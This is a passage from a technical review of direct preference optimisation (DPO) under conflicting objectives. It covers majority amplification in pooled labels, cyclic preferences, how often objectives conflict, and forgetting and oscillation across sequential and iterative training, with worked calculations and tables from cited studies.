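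Suppose 60% of the labels prefer A ($p=0.6$), β = 0.1 and the reference model gives A and B the same probability. The labels favour A by 1.5 to 1. Under the optimal policy, the odds are 1.5 raised to the power 1/β = 10, or about 58 to 1, so A gets about 98% of the probability shared by A and B. If the labels split evenly, the best margin is zero and the policy keeps the reference model's odds.

| Labels preferring A | A's probability at β = 0.1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 1 |
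|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 60% | 52% | 51% |
| 55% | 88% | 60% | 55% |
| 60% | 98% | 69% | 60% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | 94% | 80% |

Pooling opposite labels therefore gives DPO a definite optimum, which greatly amplifies the majority at the usual settings. Slocum and colleagues prove the same result for both RLHF and DPO, and put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.01, a response preferred by 51% of labellers gets a probability of 98%. The policy reproduces the labellers' shares only at β = 1, which restrains it far more than most developers want. IPO amplifies the majority less. For a 60% majority at β = 0.1, its best margin is 1.0, which gives A a probability of 73%.

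The formula also applies to weighted objectives. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and safety 0.4, and they conflict over the locked car, the policy that minimises the weighted loss explains the wedge and rod 58 times for every refusal. The weights are therefore not the proportions in which the policy gives the two responses, as a developer might assume.

Amplification is sometimes desirable. Slocum and colleagues report that raters of HH-RLHF disagree with one another 37% of the time, and that much of this is probably random error. If 60% of labellers pick the correct answer and the rest have misread the question, a policy that gives the correct answer 98% of the time is better than one that gives it 60% of the time. DPO amplifies the majority whether the minority reflects a real preference or noise because, as the derivation showed, it can't distinguish the two. Slocum and colleagues propose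 separate settings for the penalty's two functions, keeping outputs varied and keeping them close to the reference model, so that a developer can choose how much to amplify the majority.

The result also depends on the reference model. If it favours B over A by 100 to 1, then with the same 60% majority for A, the policy still favours B by 100 to 58. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a reference model that gives one response nearly all the probability can override what labellers prefer. The paper reports such collapse in experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

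This analysis assumes that the pair has many labels. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so opposite labels conflict only if the network treats similar prompts alike, for example two paraphrases of the trade question with different winners. A network that memorises each pair separately can satisfy both labels, so the formula describes real training best when the model generalises across similar prompts.

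### Majority and minority opinions during training

Yao and colleagues provide early evidence of the effect in training. They started from GlobalOpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions on global issues with a separate distribution of answers for each country. They used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the questions and write responses expressing each answer. They then built preference pairs for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, sampling the opinion in each chosen response from the country's distribution and the opinion in each rejected response at random.

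During DPO, the margin rose on pairs whose chosen response expressed the most common opinion, but it was negative and kept falling on pairs whose chosen response expressed the least common one. The pattern was the same in GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B. Yao and colleagues attribute this to conflicting loss terms that offset each other and impair training. The pooled optimum suggests a simpler explanation. When most labels on a pair favour A, the best margin for the few that favour B is the majority's margin with its sign reversed. A minority margin that falls towards that value is a sign that DPO is minimising its loss successfully. This is more worrying than a training fault because better optimisation won't fix it.

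Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO) addresses this conflict by having the model state a belief, such as a degree of agreement, before it responds. One part of the loss trains the model to give each belief a probability that matches its share in the group. The other part applies DPO to the responses, with the belief included in the input. A response that praises free trade can then be chosen after "agree" and rejected after "disagree" without the two labels contradicting each other.

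Yao and colleagues measured the result with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On the American questions, the distance between Pythia-2.8B's beliefs and the public's was 0.12 after SFT, 0.35 after DPO and 0.07 after GDPO. DPO ended further from the target than SFT in all three countries and with both models. GDPO's loss directly trains the probabilities that this measure compares, so its lead here is less impressive than it looks. An ablation supports this, as the DPO part alone barely improved the match, while the part that trains the beliefs narrowed the gap considerably. However, GDPO also did better when GPT-4o judged whether the responses agreed with the stated belief, scoring 58% against DPO's 47% with the same model.

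Later papers have mostly questioned GDPO's requirements. *A-IPO* (Wang, Ali and colleagues, 2025) says that GDPO depends heavily on dividing people correctly by group or belief. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) lists it among methods that generally require explicit group labels, which many datasets lack. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) uses GDPO as a baseline for a reinforcement learning method and notes that GDPO needs preference pairs for every cluster of users.

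The imbalance that GDPO addresses also appears in data from real annotators. *MixDPO* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two collections of human preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment, and compared margins by the annotators' level of education. Groups that contributed fewer comparisons tended to have lower margins. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) instead used DPO to train a separate model for each group, on only that group's data and with the same budget. Every model improved at predicting its group's answers, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups still widened. Pooling opposite labels in one dataset therefore cannot explain all of the inequality between groups.

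### Objectives that meet only in shared parameters

In a helpfulness pair from HH-RLHF, a user might ask how to kill a frozen computer process, with an answer marked as better than a refusal. In a harmlessness pair from a different dialogue, a user might ask how to kill a neighbour's dog, with the refusal marked as better. These labels do not contradict each other, and a reasonable person would agree with both. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) accordingly treats HH-RLHF as a shift between two data distributions.

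Learning both preferences is difficult because they have to share one network. In a hypothetical model with only two parameters, $a$ could set the general tendency to answer, while $b$ has a weak effect that depends on whether the request is innocent. The log-odds of answering over refusing are $a+0.2b$ for the computer process and $a-0.2b$ for the dog. The helpfulness pair pushes the parameters in the direction (1, 0.2) and the harmlessness pair in the direction (−1, 0.2). The cosine between these directions is −0.92, so the gradients point in almost opposite directions. Yet the model can still satisfy both preferences. With $a=0$ and $b=20$, it answers the question about the process 98% of the time and refuses the one about the dog 98% of the time.

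When two objectives label the same pair in opposite ways, any gain for one is a loss for the other, whatever the model's parameters. In the example, the gradients conflict because of how the model represents the prompts, and the conflict disappears if the model learns to tell them apart. Training on either objective alone mostly changes $a$ and makes the model worse at the other. Adding the two updates cancels the changes to $a$ and leaves a small change to $b$ in the right direction. A developer therefore cannot tell from a negative cosine between gradients whether the objectives themselves conflict.

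Consistent preferences can still conflict when responses share parameters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter θ. The policy gives the responses probabilities in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can't raise the first without lowering the second. Labels that favour the first response over the third push θ up, and labels that favour the second over either of the others push it down. With ten comparisons for each pair, DPO gave the second response, which has the highest reward, the highest probability. With fifty comparisons between the first and third and five for each of the other pairs, the probabilities became 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. This made the best response the least likely and lowered the average reward to 0.89, below the 1.0 expected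 from choosing uniformly at random. IPO and DPOP reversed the order in the same way.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Three colleagues each rank a short, a thorough and a friendly answer to the same question. The first prefers short to thorough to friendly, the second prefers thorough to friendly to short, and the third prefers friendly to short to thorough. Each ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a circle, because two of the three colleagues prefer short to thorough, two prefer thorough to friendly, and two prefer friendly to short. Three objectives that rank the answers in these ways produce the same circle.

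No reward function can fit preferences that form a circle. When every pair has the same number of labels, the Bradley–Terry model therefore rates all three answers equally, and DPO leaves the odds between them as they were in the reference model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes DPO as picking a policy from a tournament in which each label is a match, and proposes borrowing rules from voting theory. One of these rules, the maximal lottery, chooses a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. For this circle, it picks each answer a third of the time.

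DPO's ranking becomes arbitrary when some pairs are compared more often than others. Suppose the dataset compares short with thorough ten times as often as it compares the other pairs, and two-thirds of the labels for each pair still favour the same answer as before. The best fit now ranks short first, friendly second and thorough last. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the optimal policy produces the short answer about 19 times as often as the friendly one, although two of the three colleagues prefer the friendly one. This change in ranking comes entirely from the comparison counts. The fit is still a fixed point, though, and a policy can keep cycling among the answers only if the comparisons change as it trains.

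### How common conflicting pairs are

Estimates of how often objectives conflict range from 3% to 80%, largely because researchers count different things. Li and colleagues take a whole dataset and count the pairs on which any two objectives disagree. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) compares helpfulness with one other objective at a time and drops pairs that tie on either objective. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses reward models as labellers and calls a pair conflicting if the reward differences for at least two objectives have opposite signs. Its figures describe pairs that an algorithm selected for training, not the whole datasets.

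For comparison, the last column below shows the calculated share of pairs that would conflict if a separate coin toss decided the winner on each objective.

| Study | Pairs counted | Objectives | Conflicting | By coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | BeaverTails, whole dataset | 2 | 54% | 50% |
| Li and colleagues | HelpSteer, whole dataset | 3, 4, 5 | 12%, 16%, 18% | 75%, 88%, 94% |
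| Tsoi and Dönmez | HelpSteer, no ties | helpfulness with correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | 3%, 7%, 20%, 23% | 50% |
| Tsoi and Dönmez | UltraFeedback, no ties | helpfulness with instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness | 16%, 18%, 19% | 50% |
| Vu and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, selected pairs | 2 | 50–60% | 50% |
| Vu and colleagues | UltraFeedback prompts, selected pairs | 4 | 29–44% | 88% |
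| Vu and colleagues | HelpSteer prompts, selected pairs | 5 | 58–80% | 94% |

BeaverTails consists of safety-related questions, and HelpSteer is the predecessor of HelpSteer2, with human ratings of the same five qualities. Two unrelated labels would disagree on half of the pairs, so the 54% on BeaverTails mostly shows that the helpfulness of a response is a poor guide to its safety. Li and colleagues instead take the figure as a sign that helpfulness and harmlessness are strongly opposed. On HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the objectives agree far more often than they would by chance.

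Conflicting pairs make up 18% of the HelpSteer dataset but 58–80% of the selected pairs, probably for several reasons. Vu and colleagues had the policy generate new responses and scored them with reward models, whose decimal scores rarely tie, unlike the human raters' whole numbers from 0 to 4. Their selection rule also favours conflict, because it prioritises labels expected to change the policy most, measured partly by the distance between the policy's preference and an objective's predicted preference. Suppose helpfulness has a 90% chance of favouring response A and safety a 10% chance. A policy that prefers A with 90% probability is 0.8 away from safety, and a policy at 50% is 0.4 away from both. No policy can be close to both, so the rule continues to favour the pair, whereas a pair on which the objectives agree is favoured less once the policy has learned it.

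How often two objectives conflict also depends on how each is defined. Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness conflicts with verbosity on 23% of HelpSteer pairs when longer responses count as better. If a developer wants shorter responses, the same ratings conflict on 77% of pairs.

Li and colleagues tested whether conflict does harm by training on equal-sized subsets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. As the share rose, average results fell on both objectives, more so for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity. One method they tested, DPO soups, trains a separate model for each objective and then averages the parameters. At 90% conflict, its results approached those of the model before preference training. Neither of the separate models had seen a contradictory label, so the losses cannot have interfered during training. The two models probably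 learned nearly opposite changes that cancelled when averaged, much as an even split of pooled labels leaves the policy at the reference. The subsets with less conflict, however, gave developers a narrower range of trade-offs to choose from. Vu and colleagues also found that excluding conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine of their settings.

A low conflict rate doesn't guarantee that one model can improve on both objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez tested this with a variant of DPO in which a weight sets the balance between two objectives. On HelpSteer, the conflict rates predicted the results well. Helpfulness improved together with correctness and with coherence at every weight, but never together with brevity in the main experiment. On UltraFeedback, where fewer than one pair in five conflicts, every model scored worse on the second objective than the SFT model it started from.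 Much of the apparent trade-off came from long, repetitive responses. Discouraging repetition during generation raised the UltraFeedback models' scores on both objectives by 0.10 to 0.15 but barely changed the HelpSteer scores.

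## Oscillation and forgetting on a fixed dataset

Small steps on one fixed loss can't make the policy oscillate. But if the data is ordered so that training works on one objective for a while and then on another, each stretch lowers a different loss, and progress on one objective can undo progress on the other. A single switch can cause forgetting, and repeated switches can make the policy oscillate.

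### Telling the patterns apart

A developer who trains on helpfulness and harmlessness pairs may see the helpfulness margin fall. To find out why, the developer needs to score held-out pairs for each objective at regular intervals against the same reference model. Training again with the pairs in a different order then helps to separate the possible explanations.

| Pattern | Held-out margins over time | Same pairs in a new random order |
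|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | The two objectives rise and fall in turn, by amounts that don't shrink | The swings vanish, if the order caused them |
| Forgetting | The earlier objective falls after the switch and doesn't recover | The lasting fall shrinks or vanishes |
| Stable compromise | Both level off, possibly with one far below the other | Both level off at about the same values |
| Batch noise | Both fluctuate irregularly | The turning points move to other steps |

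Showing oscillation requires the margin to fall, recover and fall again, with each change larger than the differences between runs that use the same schedule but different random seeds.

Researchers also use "forgetting" in two senses, as *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of image classifiers, points out. In continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another, it means that learning a later task makes the network worse at an earlier one. *LifeAlign* (2025) applies this sense to preference training, aiming for a model that still satisfies every earlier preference after learning each new one. The other sense applies to single examples. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) counts a "forgetting event" whenever an example goes from correctly to incorrectly classified between two updates, and a "learning event" for the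 reverse.

A developer could apply these counts to DPO by recording how often the margin on each held-out pair changes sign. A single change from positive to negative is consistent with forgetting, and repeated changes may indicate oscillation. Margins near zero will also change sign by chance, so the evidence for oscillation is stronger if many pairs from one objective change together.

The measurements have to be frequent because networks can forget earlier tasks severely within the first few updates on a new task and then partly relearn them, as *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) found. Researchers who tested only at the end of each task had missed this dip, known as the stability gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports that it occurs even when the network keeps training on all the old data alongside the new. *Loss Smoothing for Stable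 Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduced the dip by replacing the abrupt switch between tasks with a gradual one. In a DPO run, a single dip of this kind would not count as forgetting or oscillation, because performance on the earlier objective recovers and does not fall again.

### A model with one prompt and two responses

The order of the data can cause oscillation by itself, as a calculation on an invented example shows. One prompt has two possible responses, A and B. Helpfulness labels favour A and safety labels favour B, as with the locked car. The policy has a free logit (the score that softmax turns into a probability) for each response, and the reference model gives each response a probability of 50%. The learning rate is 1 and β is 0.1.

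Let $d$ be A's logit minus B's. With only two responses, $d$ is the log-odds of A. It also equals the margin of A over B, because the reference model's log-odds are zero. By the DPO gradient, a helpfulness step raises A's logit by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta d)$ and lowers B's by the same amount. Writing $u=\beta d$, the two kinds of step are

$$\text{helpfulness: } u \leftarrow u+\frac{0.02}{1+e^{u}}, \qquad \text{safety: } u \leftarrow u-\frac{0.02}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

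The factor 0.02 is $2\beta^2$ times the learning rate.

If every step adds the two losses, the changes cancel at $u=0$ and the policy stays at 50%. This balance is stable, so a policy that starts near it moves back, and its log-odds halve about every 69 steps.

Now suppose that training takes $n$ helpfulness steps, then $n$ safety steps, and so on. Each step changes $u$ by less than 0.02, so a continuous curve approximates the path well. During a helpfulness block, the curve follows $(1+e^{u})\,du=0.02\,dt$, where $t$ counts steps. Once the policy has settled into a cycle, it must rise from some lowest value $-U$ to a highest value $U$ in one block and return in the next. The two values are mirror images because swapping A and B turns one block into the other. Integrating over a block gives

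$$\int_{-U}^{U}(1+e^{u})\,du \;=\; 2U+2\sinh U \;=\; 0.02\,n, \qquad \sinh U=\frac{e^{U}-e^{-U}}{2}.$$

At the turning points, the log-odds of A are $\pm U/\beta$.

| Steps per block | U | Log-odds at the turning points | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | ±0.05 | 49% to 51% |
| 10 | 0.050 | ±0.50 | 38% to 62% |
| 50 | 0.249 | ±2.49 | 8% to 92% |
| 100 | 0.490 | ±4.90 | 0.7% to 99.3% |

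Each objective gets the same number of steps over a complete cycle, so the two have equal weight in every row. The swing comes from the order of the data and grows with block length. It also requires contradictory labels in this model, but they don't cause it alone, because training on both objectives at once leaves the policy at 50%.

Which preference the final model follows then depends on when training stops. With blocks of 50, the model gives response A 92% of the time if training stops after a helpfulness block and 8% of the time if it stops after a safety block. Stopping about 23 steps into a block gives roughly 50%, which looks like a compromise but soon changes if training continues. A developer who evaluates once per complete cycle would see the same value every time and conclude that training had converged.

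The policy takes several blocks to reach this cycle. It starts at 50%, rises to 99% in the first helpfulness block, and falls to 27% in the next safety block. The next two turning points are 98% and 17%. After ten blocks, the turning points are within two percentage points of 92% and 8%.

### Learning rates and random order

The same behaviour occurs in a large family of training methods. *Incremental Gradient, Subgradient, and Proximal Methods for Convex Optimization* (Bertsekas, 2015) surveys methods that minimise a sum of losses by taking steps on one loss at a time. If the losses come in a fixed cycle and the step size is constant and small enough, the parameters typically settle into a repeating loop, approaching a different limit after each loss in the cycle. The loop's size is roughly proportional to the step size. If the step size shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate, the loop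 shrinks too and the parameters can settle at a stationary point of the summed loss.

In the two-response model with blocks of 50, cutting the learning rate from 1 to 0.1 narrows the swing from 8–92% to 44–56%. A larger β normally holds the policy closer to the reference model, but it also multiplies the gradient. With a learning rate of 1 and blocks of 10, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 widens the swing from 38–62% to 10–90%. This effect may not appear in real training, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient before each step.

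Most DPO runs reduce the learning rate over time, and this can change which preference the final policy favours. Suppose a dataset has only two blocks of 50 steps, with helpfulness first and safety second. At a constant learning rate of 1, the policy ends at 27% for A, which favours safety. If the learning rate falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the 100 steps, the helpfulness block accounts for three-quarters of the total step size, and the policy ends at 88% for A. A developer who forgets to shuffle a dataset could therefore favour either the first or the last objective, depending on the learning rate schedule.

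Shuffling removes the regular swing but leaves noise. Suppose each step uses one label, drawn at random from an equal mix of the two. Near $u=0$, each step moves $u$ up or down by about 0.01, while the average pull back towards zero is $0.005u$. The variance of $u$ then settles at about $0.01^2/(2\times0.005)=0.01$, which gives the log-odds a standard deviation of about 1. The probability of A typically varies between 27% and 73%, the same range as a regular cycle with blocks of 20 steps. Averaging 32 labels in each step narrows the range to about 46–54%.

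The size of a swing therefore can't show whether it is oscillation or noise. Timing is better evidence, because a swing caused by the order of the data has its turning points at the block boundaries in every run, while the turning points of a swing caused by noise move when the random seed changes.

Real DPO batches can be very noisy. *CompassDPO* (2026) finds that a few conflicting or high-loss pairs can dominate the update from a batch. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the variance in gradient size during one epoch on UltraFeedback. They sorted prompts by complexity, defined as the spread in perplexity (how poorly a fixed language model predicts a text) among several sampled responses. The variance was about three times as high for the most complex third of prompts as for the least complex third. A jagged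 training curve might therefore reflect a run of complex prompts rather than competing objectives.

Language models repeatedly forget and relearn training data when it comes in blocks, though the clearest measurements don't involve DPO. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to predict the text of 100 news articles. They trained it on each article for ten consecutive steps and went through the articles five times in the same order. On each pass, the loss on an article fell during its own steps and rose while the model trained on the others. This happened even though the articles, unlike opposite preference labels, didn't contradict one another.

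Yang and colleagues also found that a model's loss on an article can start to fall before the model sees that article again, which the two-response model can't reproduce. During the second pass, the loss on the first article peaked after about 60 articles, and the model recovered more than half of what it had forgotten before the article returned. When the researchers reshuffled the other articles on each pass, the loss kept rising until the article returned. A turning point slightly before a block boundary could therefore still be an effect of order, at least when the order is regular.

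### Sequential DPO on four datasets

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, by Bhandari and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on forgetting in DPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two objectives in sequence, using four pairs of objectives and training each pair in both orders. Each stage was a single pass through up to 9,000 training pairs. The second stage used the model from the first stage as its reference, but the researchers always measured margins against the original model. The margins below include the factor β = 0.3. Accuracy means preference accuracy on held-out pairs, where 50% is neutral.

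| Dataset and order | Margin on first objective, after stage 1 → stage 2 | Accuracy on first objective | Accuracy on second objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% | 38.1% → 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% | 41.1% → 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2: verbose, then coherent | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% | 51.2% → 59.8% |
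| HelpSteer2: coherent, then verbose | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% | 45.3% → 83.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% | 51.4% → 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% | 73.5% → 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following, then honest | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% | 84.3% → 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback: honest, then instruction-following | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% | 85.8% → 87.9% |

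On HH-RLHF, the model partly forgot the earlier objective in both training orders. Training on harmlessness second removed 69% of the helpfulness margin, and training on helpfulness second removed 24% of the harmlessness margin. Accuracy on the earlier objective stayed above 50% in both cases.

The order mattered less for the final model than these percentages suggest. With harmlessness first, the final margins were 0.707 for harmlessness and 0.283 for helpfulness. With helpfulness first, they were 0.609 and 0.228. Harmlessness had the larger margin in both orders, so the final margins didn't simply depend on which preference was trained last. This differs from the two-response model at a constant learning rate, probably because the objectives in HH-RLHF mostly use different prompts, so one network can satisfy both. Bhandari and colleagues found less than 1% overlap in prompts and no pairs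 with reversed labels. Training on harmlessness first gave slightly better results on both objectives, but the study used one random seed, and the accuracies differ by only about two percentage points. With 1,000 test pairs, the sampling error on each accuracy is about 1.5 points.

On HelpSteer2, performance on the earlier objective again fell in both orders. Verbosity's margin fell by 0.273 from 4.048, or 7%, and coherence's fell by 0.205 from 0.925, or 22%. These percentages are difficult to compare because verbosity produced much larger margins than coherence. The gap is smaller in accuracy, which fell by 6 points for verbosity and 9 for coherence.

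On PKU-SafeRLHF, when harmlessness training followed helpfulness training, the average helpfulness margin nearly doubled, but helpfulness accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. The average can rise while accuracy falls if some pairs gain a lot and a larger number lose a little. Reporting only one of these measures would therefore hide either the gain in margin or the loss of accuracy. When helpfulness training came second, harmlessness accuracy stayed at about 96% and the harmlessness margin rose. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to a strong safety signal, because many harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe response.

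On UltraFeedback, the two objectives supported each other. Training for instruction-following raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3% before the model had trained on any honesty pairs. The second stage was therefore close to extra training on the same preference. During it, the margin on instruction-following rose from 8.2 to 15.1, but accuracy rose by less than three percentage points. Much of the increase in margin probably comes from the unbounded growth that DPO produces whenever labels agree, so it is a poor measure of how much more the model learned.

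These results show that a second round of DPO doesn't always damage the first, even when the settings stay nearly the same. They don't show how to avoid damage when it occurs. In the related case of DPO and SFT, however, *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) proves that training on the two losses in sequence can leave a gap from the best joint solution that doesn't shrink to zero. The two-response model behaves similarly, in that a longer final block takes the policy further from 50%.

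The sequential study can't provide evidence of oscillation, because each run switches objectives only once. On HH-RLHF, the margin for the first objective, whether harmlessness or helpfulness, rose and then fell after the switch. A third stage on the first objective would show whether its margin recovers, and a fourth on the second objective would show whether it falls again. The study also scored fixed responses rather than generating new text, so a smaller helpfulness margin doesn't establish that users would get less helpful answers.

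### Which pairs lose their margins

An average can hide opposite changes in individual pairs, so Bhandari and colleagues also tracked each held-out pair. They measured the average log-probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected response, without a reference model. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, this difference rose for 39% of the helpfulness pairs and fell for most of the others. On UltraFeedback, it rose for about 80% of pairs in both training orders.

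They then sorted the pairs by their margin after the first stage and divided them into four equal groups. The table shows the average change in each group during the second stage for four of the eight runs. Positive numbers are gains.

| Run, with the objective measured | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness, after harmlessness training | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 |
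| HelpSteer2, coherence, after verbosity training | +0.035 | +0.007 | −0.007 | −0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness, after helpfulness training | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty, after instruction-following training | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 |

On HH-RLHF, the model lost most on the helpfulness pairs that it had ranked most confidently. On PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback, it gained most on such pairs. The study's interpretation is that later training acts selectively on different parts of the data. A simpler possible explanation for three of the rows is that the second stage shrinks or stretches all margins by about the same proportion, so the largest margins change most in absolute terms.

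In the HelpSteer2 coherence row, by contrast, low margins rise and high margins fall. Regression to the mean could produce this pattern without any special effect of verbosity training. Some pairs will be in the highest quarter partly by chance after the first stage, and further training will tend to bring their margins back towards the average. Several runs with different seeds would help to separate this effect from real forgetting.

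The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. After coherence training, the average verbosity margin against the original model fell, as the earlier table shows, but the per-token margin rose for 61% of verbosity pairs. Chosen and rejected responses in these pairs probably differ systematically in length, so dividing by the number of tokens matters more here than elsewhere.

### Whether opposing gradients cause forgetting

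Bhandari and colleagues conclude that direct opposition between gradients is probably not the main cause of forgetting. During the second stage, they compared the current gradient with the gradient of the earlier objective on a fixed batch. Across all eight runs, the average cosine was between −0.007 and +0.028, or angles of about 88 to 90 degrees. They describe this evidence as suggestive and offer drift, unequal signal strength or lack of exposure to the earlier data as possible causes instead.

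The cosines are evidence against strong and consistent opposition, such as the −0.92 in the earlier two-parameter example. But cosines are also near zero on UltraFeedback (+0.004 and −0.001), where training on either objective greatly improved the other. Since the test did not detect such clear agreement, it may also miss disagreement of similar strength.

Noise is a likely reason. A gradient from a small batch reflects the particular pairs in it as well as the objective they share. If the shared part made up 1% of each gradient's squared length and the rest were unrelated, the gradients of two exactly opposed objectives would have a measured cosine of −0.01. The HH-RLHF runs gave −0.004 and −0.007, so this measurement can't rule out opposition that builds up over 281 steps.

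The changes in behaviour also suggest some opposition between the objectives. On HH-RLHF, first-stage training on harmlessness lowered the helpfulness margin from 0 to −0.508, and first-stage training on helpfulness lowered the harmlessness margin to −0.362. In both cases, the updates overall moved the policy against the other objective's labels. The study measured cosines only during the second stage, so these measurements don't explain the initial drops.

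A second test compared changes in the parameters themselves. The study used LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains an adapter, a set of added parameters equal to about 1% of the model's size. The second stage moved the adapter by 4.5–16.1% of its length, at nearly a right angle to the adapter from the first stage. Bhandari and colleagues take this as a sign that later training doesn't directly reverse earlier training.

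This test reveals little, because the adapter starts with large random values. LoRA adds the product of two small matrices to each of the network's weight matrices. Under the usual default, one starts with random values and the other with zeros. In this study's adapter, the random values alone would have a total length of about 48.9, and the reported lengths after the first stage are between 48.8 and 49.4 for every dataset. If the researchers used that default, the test mostly compared the second stage's changes with random starting values, and it would give a right angle even if the second stage undid much of the first. Subtracting the starting values would make the comparison more informative.

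Direct opposition therefore remains a possible cause of the forgetting on HH-RLHF. Methods that correct conflicting gradients might help, but this study can't show how much. It is also limited to one model and to adapter training, which may restrict how the two objectives interfere.

### The lack of published reversals

Multi-objective DPO could plausibly oscillate during training, but no published training curve appears to show this on a fixed set of preference pairs. The closest studies report a steady trade-off or decline.

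Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, come closest to the measurement needed. They trained models to write summaries that were both high in quality and concise, using 92,858 examples. In 60% of these, the higher-quality summary was longer, so the two objectives gave opposite labels. Every 100 steps, they used 2,000 held-out pairs to measure how strongly the model preferred the chosen summary on each objective. When the weights were unequal, DPO with a weighted sum of losses generally improved the objective with the larger weight while worsening the other.

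This result matches the optimum for pooled labels, which favours the more heavily weighted objective on every fully opposed pair. Chen and colleagues say that simply combining conflicting objectives can make training unstable, but their results are evidence of a poor compromise between the objectives. They don't report that performance on either objective repeatedly rose and fell.

Other measurements on fixed data also show no reversals. In Yao and colleagues' opinion experiments, majority and minority margins moved steadily apart. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, studied preference pairs in which the chosen response scores worse on a separate criterion, such as length or safety. They call the resulting problem drift and derive a statistic that indicates before training whether a dataset will correct itself. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023),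 which introduced a multi-objective version of DPO, reports training dynamics similar to those of ordinary DPO. Training with several objectives is therefore not always unstable.

Some papers use "instability" and similar terms for different problems. *LookAlike* (2025) uses "training instability" for a decline in quality after a few epochs. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) discusses "performance oscillation", but attributes it to repeated rounds in which the reference model changes. Vu and colleagues found that the average reward of some competing methods fell sharply in later rounds, but each round added new pairs, so the dataset was not fixed.

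Few researchers have looked for oscillation in the right conditions, so the lack of published curves is only weak evidence against it. Most shuffle their data, which prevents long blocks, and many report only final scores. For now, the case for oscillation on fixed data depends more on argument than on measurement. Mathematically, oscillation is likely when training uses long blocks, the objectives strongly conflict and the learning rate stays high. When the data is well shuffled and the steps are small, a falling margin is more likely to come from a lasting trade-off or ordinary noise.

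## Oscillation across repeated rounds of training

In iterative DPO, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, people or a reward model compare them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The updated policy then generates the responses for the next round, and many developers also use it as the new reference model.

Each round has its own loss, because fresh responses change which pairs the loss covers and a new reference model resets every margin to zero. After the reset, a policy that is already far from the SFT model can move just as far again. Small steps on one fixed loss can't make the policy oscillate, but it can oscillate across rounds because lowering one round's loss can raise another's.

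Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that such a loop can oscillate indefinitely, even if every round finds its best possible policy. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who trained models to write concise summaries.)

### The best policy for one round

Most of the analysis concerns IPO, the squared-error relative of DPO, because its best policy has a simple formula. Take one prompt with a fixed list of possible responses. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a labeller prefers response $i$ to response $j$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the sampler draws responses for comparison. One round of IPO then gives

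$$\pi_{\text{new}}(i)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)\,e^{\,b\,(P\mu)_i}, \qquad b=\frac{1}{\beta}.$$

The quantity $(P\mu)_i$ is response $i$'s average win rate against responses from the sampler. The paper writes the exponent as $\beta P\mu$, where a larger β means a weaker pull towards the reference model, the opposite of β in DPO. Here $b$ stands for the paper's β, and β keeps its DPO meaning. The common setting β = 0.1 corresponds to $b=10$.

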